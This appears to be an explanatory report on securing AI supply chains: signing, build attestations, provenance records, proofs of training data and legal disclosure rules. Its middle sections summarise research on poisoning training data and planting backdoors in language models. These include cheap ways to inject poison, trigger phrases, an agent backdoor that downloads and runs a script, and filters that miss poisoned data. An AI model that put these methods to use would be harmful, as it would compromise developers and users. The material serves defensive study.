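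A build attestation is a signed record of how a build system produced a file. It includes the file's hash, the source code it came from and the system that built it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, defines three levels of assurance for builds:

| SLSA build level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built |
| 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record |
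| 3 | Isolation between builds, with the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps |

LiteLLM added SLSA attestations so that users could check independently that a release came from the company and that nobody had changed it since.

Attestations would have been more useful against the March attack than the October one. In March, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's build system and uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. If LiteLLM had already been publishing attestations, users could have noticed that these releases had none. In October, the attacker used the official build system to produce the malicious package, so it would have passed a check that confirmed only that it came from that system. A stricter check of the source repository might have revealed the attack, but only if the attestation recorded the malicious repository and the user knew which repository to expect.

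### Signing a model

A digital signature lets a user check who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The Model Signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) calculates a hash for every file in an AI model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest.

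Suppose a toy model file contains only the five characters "hello". Under SHA-256, a standard hash function, its hash begins 2cf24dba, and the developer signs a manifest containing that hash. An attacker then changes the first byte, so that the file contains "Hello". The new hash begins 185f8db3. The user's software checks both the signature on the manifest and the hash of the file:

| What the user receives | Hash of the file | Hash in the manifest | Signature on the manifest | Result |
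|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original file | 2cf24dba… | 2cf24dba… | Valid | Verification succeeds |
| The changed file | 185f8db3… | 2cf24dba… | Valid | Verification fails because the hashes differ |
| The changed file and an edited manifest | 185f8db3… | 185f8db3… | Invalid | Verification fails because the signature does not match |

An attacker who changes a file can edit the manifest to match, but can't produce a valid signature for the manifest without the private key. The check works the same way for a 130-gigabyte file, although calculating the hash takes longer.

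Private keys can be stolen, so Sigstore, a free public signing service, lets signers avoid keeping one. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as a company email account or a build system's own identity. Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. Model Signing can use either Sigstore or an ordinary key. LiteLLM signed its Docker images with a stored key after March, replaced the key after October, and switched to the keyless method in November.

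Users also need a trustworthy way to get the public key. LiteLLM publishes its key on GitHub and recommends downloading it from a specific version of the code, which nobody can alter without changing its identifier. Its more convenient alternative relies on GitHub's protection rules, which an attacker with an owner's token, like the one in October, could probably switch off.

A model with a valid signature can still be unsafe. If someone poisoned the training data and the developer signed the resulting model without noticing, the user's check would succeed because the file is the one the developer released. The check would also succeed if an attacker took over the release process. LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious October release, and keyless signing would not have changed that. Signatures also don't protect users who don't check them, and because verification happens on the user's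 machine, download counts don't show how many do.

### What ETSI and NIST ask of developers

Principle 7 of ETSI's standard EN 304 223 requires developers and "system operators", the organisations that deploy a model, to follow secure software supply chain processes, but does not specify which ones. A foundation model developer that runs its own API would normally count as both. An operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model or component must be able to justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier offers it, and must share the document with end users. The developer and operator must also assess the risk and have controls to reduce it.

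The most specific requirement in Principle 7 is that developers and operators re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Unlike a signature check, these evaluations test how the model behaves. They could reveal that a downloaded model no longer refuses dangerous requests, but they would probably miss a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase.

Other parts of the standard are also relevant to the incidents of 2026. ETSI requires a risk assessment for every external component, which would include LiteLLM, and due diligence on external providers, which would include Mercor. Development must take place in dedicated environments that give each user and program only the access it needs. However, the standard does not require signatures, build attestations or bills of materials, and it mentions bills of materials only in a reference to American government guidance.

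The American counterpart, which is voluntary for private companies, is NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It adds AI-specific recommendations to NIST's general framework for secure software development. For example, it extends the framework's advice on secure code storage to weights, training pipelines and reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. It also recommends that developers check all source code for vulnerabilities before use, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

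Booth and colleagues describe their guidance as a starting point and "not a checklist". Each organisation should choose practices according to its risks, costs and circumstances, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has followed the guidance.

Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that some methods from ordinary software work less well for models. Engineers can track every version of their source code and, with care, rebuild the same program from it, but all the data and processing that produce a model's final weights are hard to track. An outsider who doubts a developer's account of a large training run can't cheaply repeat it. Booth and colleagues recommend applying secure practices as far as possible and documenting what those practices do not cover.

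When several companies are involved, they suggest that the buyer of an AI system agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for each practice and how each company will show that it has done its part. A developer could make a similar agreement with a data supplier, for instance to require lock files, prompt cancellation of exposed keys and notice of any breach within a fixed time.

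## How training data is poisoned and how records help detect it

A developer can write security terms into a contract with a data supplier, but most pre-training data comes from websites whose owners have no contract with the developer. An outsider who wants to poison a model needs a way to get material into the training set without accessing the developer's systems. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do this. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the data, and studied the effects of those changes.

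### Replacing a listed image

Many large datasets are lists of web addresses. Each entry in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, gives an image's address and a caption, and developers have to download the images themselves. Publishing only the list saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems, but an image can change between the day the maintainer lists it and the day a developer downloads it. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this gap split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

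The simplest way to control a web address is to buy its domain name. Domain names are leased, and anybody can register one after its owner stops paying. Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets, found those that had expired and were for sale, and ranked them by the number of images per dollar. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

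These small shares are enough for some attacks. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on it. In 60% of their attempts, the model mislabelled the image they had targeted. An attacker can't change the captions, so the researchers used addresses whose captions already suited the attack.

The researchers also registered some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none.

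### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Developers normally train on a downloaded snapshot of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Wikipedia produces these snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month by copying its articles in a fixed order. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But a malicious edit that is live when its article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning poisoning.

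The attacker needs to know when Wikipedia will copy a particular article. Wikipedia publishes the start time of each snapshot, and the copying runs at a similar speed every time, so

copy time ≈ start of this snapshot + (copy time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot).

If the last snapshot started at midnight and reached an article at 09:20, and the new one starts at 02:00, the attacker should expect it to reach the article at about 11:20. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. Carlini and colleagues combined this error with data on how quickly volunteers revert edits, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for 35 other languages was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and Wikipedia would probably block an account that vandalised thousands of pages in a day.

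Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order over a longer period, or by holding each snapshot back while moderators correct it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

### Posting poison in public comments

Most of a language model's training data comes from general web crawls, and only a small part comes from Wikipedia and lists of images. An attacker may not know in advance which crawled pages the developer will use. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who posts automated comments on a huge number of pages, hoping that some will end up in the training data. They added simulated comments to saved copies of pages and ran the results through the filters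 used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page survives filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | about 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset has to post on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated tools. They ruled out using online advertisements because the text of the ads does not appear in the crawled page.

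### How many documents an attacker needs

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had previously measured poison as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, larger models would be safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would need more poison to reach the same percentage.

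Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received the usual 20 tokens of training data per parameter, and the others received either half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

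They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not protect it.

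The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the trigger worked.

Clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned data meant to make a model answer Michael in German. Gemma-3-4B did not learn this behaviour from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, but did learn it from some mixtures of poisoned and clean examples. With only 500 poisoned examples, however, adding a great deal of clean data weakened the poison again.

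Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and of limited use to most attackers. Souly and colleagues left open whether more harmful behaviours need more documents, whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later stages of training, and which defences work. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison also depends on how far training has progressed, so the number needed is unlikely to be 250 documents in every case. Poisoning through comments may also take more than 250, because the comments in Graf and colleagues' study averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

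### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed the first two of these questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. All the data used after pre-training was clean. The attacker's goal was to make the agent download a script from a particular address and run it. Because the attacker controls that address, they can change what the script does at any time after the model's release.

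In the more dangerous version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could appear in an Anthropic employee's ordinary work, so the attacker would not have to send the agent anything. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. A trigger made of rare characters was much less effective, with a rate of 10.5% in the largest model.

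The attack's success also depended on how the poisoned documents were written. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection as a fact, for example in a note about a routine software fix. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the imitated conversations had a success rate of 3.2% and the plain statements 92.7%. This makes filtering harder, because a false statement in a technical note looks much more ordinary than a scripted conversation. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor either, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

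This attack needed far more than 250 documents, since a poison rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000. An attacker would have to post comments on some 370 million pages to place that many, given the comment survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured. When Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare-character trigger, the command appeared for 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. It is unclear whether much larger models would need fewer documents. The success rate rose with model size in these experiments, but Graf and colleagues, who used poison to make models favour one company over a rival, found that less of the effect remained in larger models after fine-tuning.

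### Poisoning the data used after pre-training

An attacker with access to the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning may need only a few poisoned examples. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested attacks that insert a chosen kind of detail, such as a year or a place, into a model's answers to one type of task. Ten poisoned examples were enough to teach the behaviour. These examples contained seven different years, but the models inserted an average of 39 different years in their answers.

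Developers can read or filter a small dataset more thoroughly than a web crawl, but filters do not reliably detect poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on data in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) went further by testing a filter that knew which target to look for. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to general questions. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to praise it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "A software intermediary" as an explanation of what an API is. When they trained GPT-4.1 on these answers and asked it to name its favourites, it named the United Kingdom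 about half the time, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data. One judge model was told the target and exactly how the attack worked, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining data still named the United Kingdom 56% of the time. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced this only to 44%.

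Rewriting works better against other kinds of poison. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that rewriting the data before fine-tuning protected models against backdoors. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed odd strings from web text but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. It probably fails when the poison is in the meaning or style of the text rather than in particular words.

Phantom Transfer requires the attacker to supply a large share of the data. In most of the experiments every example was poisoned, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack's success therefore depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. A stranger on the internet could not easily supply such a large share of a fine-tuning dataset, but a data supplier, or someone who had broken into its systems, might.

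### Building a record that others can check

If filters miss poisoned data, the developer has to rely on its provenance records. To make these records checkable, it stores a cryptographic hash of each file with the file's source and download time. A training set may contain billions of files, so comparing every hash is slow and the full list is awkward to publish. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, reduces the list to a single hash.

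Real trees use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy function is enough to show the method. Number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26. To hash a three-letter file, add the first number, twice the second and three times the third, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Suppose a dataset has four files:

| File | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 + 2×1 + 3×20 = 65 | 65 |
| dog | 4 + 2×15 + 3×7 = 55 | 55 |
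| sun | 19 + 2×21 + 3×14 = 103 | 6 |
| sea | 19 + 2×5 + 3×1 = 32 | 32 |

Next, combine the hashes in pairs. Take twice the left hash plus three times the right one, and again keep the remainder after dividing by 97:

- "cat" and "dog": 2×65 + 3×55 = 295, which leaves 4
- "sun" and "sea": 2×6 + 3×32 = 108, which leaves 11
- the two results: 2×4 + 3×11 = 41

The last number, 41, is the root. If somebody changes "sun" to "fun", that file's hash becomes 90, the right-hand pair gives 82, and the root becomes 60. Anyone who knows the root should be 41 can tell something has changed. They can also compare the two halves of the tree to find the changed file without checking the others.

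The developer can use the tree to prove that "sun" is in the dataset without revealing the other files. The developer provides the file and two numbers, 32 and 4. A verifier hashes "sun" to get 6, combines 6 with 32 to get 11, and combines 4 with 11 to get 41, which matches the published root. The proof stays short as the dataset grows. For a billion files, it needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte with SHA-256.

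The toy function would be useless for security, because the file "aaa" also has the hash 6 and could replace "sun" without changing the root. Nobody knows how to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The developer then puts the root in a manifest, along with the dataset's name, date and number of files, and signs it in the same way as a model. One signature covers every file. After that, a log has to connect this dataset to the one that the developer finally trains on, since filtering may delete most of what a crawler collects. If a filter deletes "cat" and "dog", the remaining two files have the root 11, and the log might read:

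| Entry | Action | Root before | Root after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Download four files | none | 41 |
| 2 | Run version 1.2 of the quality filter | 41 | 11 |
| 3 | Train version 1 of the model, and record the hash of its weights | 11 | 11 |

An auditor with access to the data can rerun version 1.2 of the filter and check whether it turns dataset 41 into dataset 11. The third entry links the model to its data.

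Each entry should also contain the hash of the previous entry, so that anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate the hashes in all later entries. A developer could still secretly rewrite its entire log unless it regularly publishes the latest hash or deposits it with an outsider. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log for datasets, like the one browsers use to check website certificates. Such a log would also reveal a maintainer who gave different versions of a dataset to different people.

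### What the NSA and CISA recommend

The NSA's *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends hashing data in storage and in transit, and keeping a signed, append-only database of where data came from and how it changed. Under the guidance, whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision using a method that can withstand quantum computers. The developer should verify the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run and audit the data if the check fails.

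The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that use AI. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance could still affect foundation model developers, because it advises their customers to ask them to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. This is a fairly weak promise, since a developer that never checks for poisoned data can truthfully say it knows of none.

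Web crawls have no trusted original to compare hashes against, and the NSA's guidance calls filtering them "a best-effort endeavor". The NSA suggests trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, and it advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it. Requiring many sites would stop an attacker who had bought one expired domain. It would do less against the automated comments that Graf and colleagues studied, because that attacker posts on many sites.

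The guidance also advised adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. But five months later, Souly and colleagues found that even a twentyfold increase in clean data made little difference.

### Which attacks a record can catch

Whether a hash check stops an attack depends on when the poison arrived:

| Attack | Does a hash check catch it? | Reason |
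|---|---|---|
| The new owner of an expired domain replaces a listed image | Yes | The download differs from what the maintainer recorded |
| An intruder alters the dataset in the developer's storage | Yes | The root changes |
| Someone edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot | No | The hash of the snapshot covers the edit |
| A crawler collects a page with a poisoned comment | No | The developer has no earlier version to compare |
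| A contractor writes poisoned examples | No | The file is exactly what the contractor supplied |

Provenance therefore prevents only the first two attacks, and even then checking it can discard harmless data. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now come with image hashes, which a popular download tool can check. But websites often resize and re-encode their images, which changes the hashes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A comparison that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers know how to fool it.

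Records are more useful after somebody has identified a bad source. If a contractor turns out to have planted examples, the developer can use the records to find everything that person supplied and every model that trained on it. A source field helps less when poisoned comments are scattered over 190,000 unrelated pages. The developer would then have to search for the trigger or the planted claim, which it can do only if it has kept the text, because it can't search a hash for a phrase.

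Deleting poisoned documents from a dataset does not remove their effect from a model already trained on them. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor slowly and unevenly, and the one that Hu and colleagues planted survived all of post-training. A developer that saved copies of the model during training and recorded the order of the data could go back to an earlier copy. But if 250 poisoned documents are spread at random, the first will on average appear 0.4% of the way through training, so going back to a completely clean copy would preserve almost none of the training. A copy from 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100 of them, too few to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests.

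Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop a malicious command even if nobody finds the poison. Draganov and colleagues want developers to combine provenance with audits of the finished model. In their tests, direct questions led an auditor to suspect every model with an open bias, but also about 30% of clean models. The questions worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

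### Proving what went into a model

A log can also be false, since a developer could publish the root of a clean dataset and secretly train on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider which data produced a set of weights. One of its methods relies on a model being briefly better at predicting text it has just been trained on. An outsider with copies of the model from different points in training can test whether this happened for the declared data at the declared time. Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that such a test can confirm the declared data and still miss a small amount of undeclared data, which may be enough for a poisoning attack.

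A stricter approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. In ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys, a developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the data without seeing it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes using provenance records to establish which data was eligible for training, and proofs to establish which data the developer used. The proofs are slow to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters. A large language model has thousands of times as many parameters and needs many thousands of steps.

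Liu and Sharma accept a small chance of error in return for speed. At each training step, their system records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It then repeats a random sample of the steps to see whether the declared data really produces the recorded change. In a simplified version, if the system repeats each step with probability *p*, a developer that cheats in *k* steps escapes with probability

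(1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the system repeats 1% of the training steps, someone who adds undeclared data in a single step goes undetected 99% of the time, but someone who adds 250 poisoned documents in 250 different steps goes undetected about 8% of the time. For a model with 2 billion parameters, recording and checking slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

In the practical version, some of the software runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer cannot copy or alter it without detection. A determined developer with full control of the hardware might be able to do so. Liu and Sharma describe a version with stronger cryptographic guarantees, but it would be slower.

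Proofs of this kind protect outsiders from a dishonest developer, but they don't keep poison out of an honest developer's dataset. If the declared dataset includes a poisoned page, the proof still succeeds, because the developer did train on that page. A proof can also show that a particular file, such as a page since exposed as poisoned, was absent, but it covers only that exact text, not a copy with one word changed.

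## What records of training data the rules require

The rules that apply to foundation model developers require written descriptions of the training data, mostly for the benefit of regulators, copyright holders and consumers. None of them requires cryptographic proofs. The descriptions can be much less detailed than a record kept for security, which needs the address and collection time of every page so that a poisoned page can be traced. A customer comparing two chatbots may need only a few paragraphs.

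### Documents for authorities and customers

The fullest description of training data that the EU AI Act requires is confidential. It is part of the technical documentation that a provider must write and give to the AI Office or a national authority on request. *Annex XI* sets out the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The item on data, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, covers the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, their main characteristics, and curation methods such as cleaning and filtering. Providers must also explain how they obtained and selected the data, and how they checked for unsuitable sources and bias.

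Companies that build products on the model receive less information. The European Commission's text of Annex XII entitles them to know the type and provenance of the data and the curation methods, but not the number of data points or the checks on sources.

Neither annex mentions hashes, collection dates or the addresses of individual pages. In practice, "provenance" means something much coarser than the page-by-page log the word could suggest. The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, published by the European Commission (2025), covers both annexes and includes a documentation form with a set of provenance boxes for categories such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data.

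### Summaries for the public

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must publish it by the time the model goes on the EU market. If they train the model further on new data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

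The template requires different levels of detail for different sources, partly to protect trade secrets. Providers name large public datasets but can describe most private ones in general terms. For material they crawled themselves, they give the crawler's name and the collection period. They also list the top 10% of domains, according to the European Commission. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer. If a crawl covered two million domains, a large company would list 200,000 and a small one 1,000.

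It is unclear how to rank the domains. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty about whether the 10% applies to each type of content or to all content combined, and about how to measure size. Suppose a crawl covers ten domains, including an encyclopaedia with the most text and a photo site with the most images. A single ranking by file size would probably list the photo site and omit the encyclopaedia. Separate rankings for text and images would include both.

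California's AB 2013, now California Civil Code section 3111, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the statute lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, the purpose of the data, any cleaning, and the dates of collection and first use. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they used synthetic data.

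AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022, with narrow exceptions such as national defence. It has no size threshold and no general exemption for open models, so it would apply to the small developer in the earlier comparison, whom SB 53 does not cover. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that it may also apply to companies that substantially modify somebody else's model. The law does not require a list of domains.

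### Records for security and content control

ETSI's standard EN 304 223 is the only one of these instruments that justifies its data records as a defence against poisoning. Principle 8 requires developers ("shall") to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It only recommends ("should") recording the page address and the time of collection. A developer could therefore claim conformity with an entry such as "web crawl, spring 2026", which would be almost useless for tracing a poisoned page.

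The standard has two other gaps. It specifically requires developers to document the origins of data from public sources, but only recommends listing the sources of fine-tuning data and human feedback. It also requires them to release hashes of model components, but not of datasets. However, Principle 2 requires an audit trail for the management of datasets throughout their life, so developers have to record changes such as deletions.

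China's GB/T 45654-2025 combines source records with tests of the content. Its requirements grew out of TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, which specifies a different record for each kind of source:

| Source | Record the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Open-source dataset | The licence |
| The developer's own crawl | Collection records |
| Bought data | A valid contract, with the supplier's assurances about origin, quality and security |
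| User input | Proof of the user's authorisation |

TC260-003 requires developers to sample a source before collecting from it, and to reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules, which cover political content, violence and discrimination. The developer then tests the training set as a whole. People check at least 4,000 random items, and 96% of those must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that must be acceptable.

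These thresholds are suited to finding common problems, not poisoned pages. If a dataset of 1.9 billion pages contains 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 0.05% chance of including any of them. The software's 10% sample would include about 25, but a keyword filter is unlikely to flag a page that looks ordinary. Even if all 25 failed the check, the dataset would still pass.

### One record for a web crawl

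A developer can keep one detailed record and derive the various documents from it. The example below describes an invented dataset, Lantern-Web. The third column shows which rules require each field, at least in general terms.

| Field | Entry | Asked for by | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Lantern-Web 3 | EN 304 223 | Security |
| Sources | 2 million domains, with the address of every page | Annex XI, EU template, AB 2013, EN 304 223, China | Security, copyright |
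| Collection time | 3–28 March 2026, with a time for every page | EU template and AB 2013 (overall period), EN 304 223 (recommended for every page) | Security, copyright |
| Method | The developer's own crawler, LanternBot | Annex XI, EU template, EN 304 223, China | Security, copyright |
| Opt-outs | A copy of each site's instructions to crawlers | EU template (description of measures only), China | Copyright |
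| Size | 1.9 billion pages, 2.4 trillion tokens | Annex XI, EU template and AB 2013 (ranges allowed) | Oversight |
| Filtering | Quality filter 1.2 removed 24% of the pages | Annex XI, AB 2013 | Security, oversight |
| Rights | Mostly copyrighted, no licences bought | AB 2013 | Copyright |
| Personal information | Some, after removal of email addresses and phone numbers | AB 2013 | Privacy |
| Bias check | Languages and regions compared with targets | Annex XI | Oversight |
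| Content sample | 3,884 of 4,000 pages acceptable (97.1%) | China | Content control |
| Use | Pre-training of Lantern 2, from 14 April 2026 | AB 2013, EN 304 223 | Security, oversight |
| Hash | Root of the hash tree | None of these rules | Security |
| Changes | 2 May: 310 pages deleted after a report of poisoning | EN 304 223 | Security |

The page addresses and times are useful for both security and copyright. The same search that traces poisoned pages can show whether LanternBot kept collecting a newspaper's articles after the newspaper blocked it on 10 March, which can help settle a copyright dispute. Settling the dispute also requires the saved copy of the site's instructions, because the site may have changed them since.

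The hash is the only important security field that none of the five rules requires, although the NSA's guidance recommends it. Hashes are of limited use for copyright because they identify only exact copies.

The full record needs protection too. It describes the developer's data strategy in detail and may contain personal information in page addresses, so an intruder who copied it would learn far more than the public summary reveals. ETSI requires proportionate protection for potentially confidential training data but does not specifically mention records about that data.

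### What developers have published

Large developers were slow to use the EU template. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a few days after the duty took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of the training data in the documents accompanying the two models. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

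The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had assessed 39 summaries by the time enforcement began and could not find another 20 that it thought the Act required, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The running list of missing summaries in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* has included those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Veo 3.1 and IBM's Granite 4.1 Vision. The lab calls its analysis preliminary, and some of these models may share a summary with another model. It complains that Google covers families of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries that often reveal important differences between related models.

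OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed template can reveal. OpenAI published it on time, dated the day before the model's release. It gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the template's top range, which could mean 11 trillion or 100 trillion. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. OpenAI filled in the field for the most relevant domains with categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", without naming any domains.

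Some answers are more useful. OpenAI names its crawler, explains how site owners can block it, and gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for some of the data. Site owners can use this information to keep the crawler off future pages, but they can't learn from it whether OpenAI used their older pages.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is even vaguer, covering all the company's systems in five short paragraphs and naming no dataset. It says that OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018, but the EU summary dates the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013, before OpenAI existed. The earlier data could have come from an archive of older pages, such as Common Crawl, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

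Goodwin says Anthropic's disclosure does not identify specific datasets either, and expects other developers to model their disclosures on these two. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues from the style and formatting of Anthropic's disclosure that Claude wrote it, and that the large developers are not taking the law seriously. Style is weak evidence of authorship, and an AI-written disclosure could still be accurate, so the missing dataset names are a more serious problem.

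Developers can provide more detail. Researchers who assessed the summaries reported in Tech Policy Press that open-source developers were the most transparent. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the latest version of Apertus, an open model. When the institute released the first Apertus models in 2025, it also published code for reconstructing their training data, from which outsiders can learn more than from a completed template.

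### xAI's challenge to the Californian law

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The next day, xAI published a short disclosure that it said gave away no secrets. It argued that full compliance would require more.

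The company argues that the law is unconstitutional because it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. The company asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's claims too general. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods unusual. He also doubted that the word "dataset" was too vague, since xAI had used it throughout its complaint.

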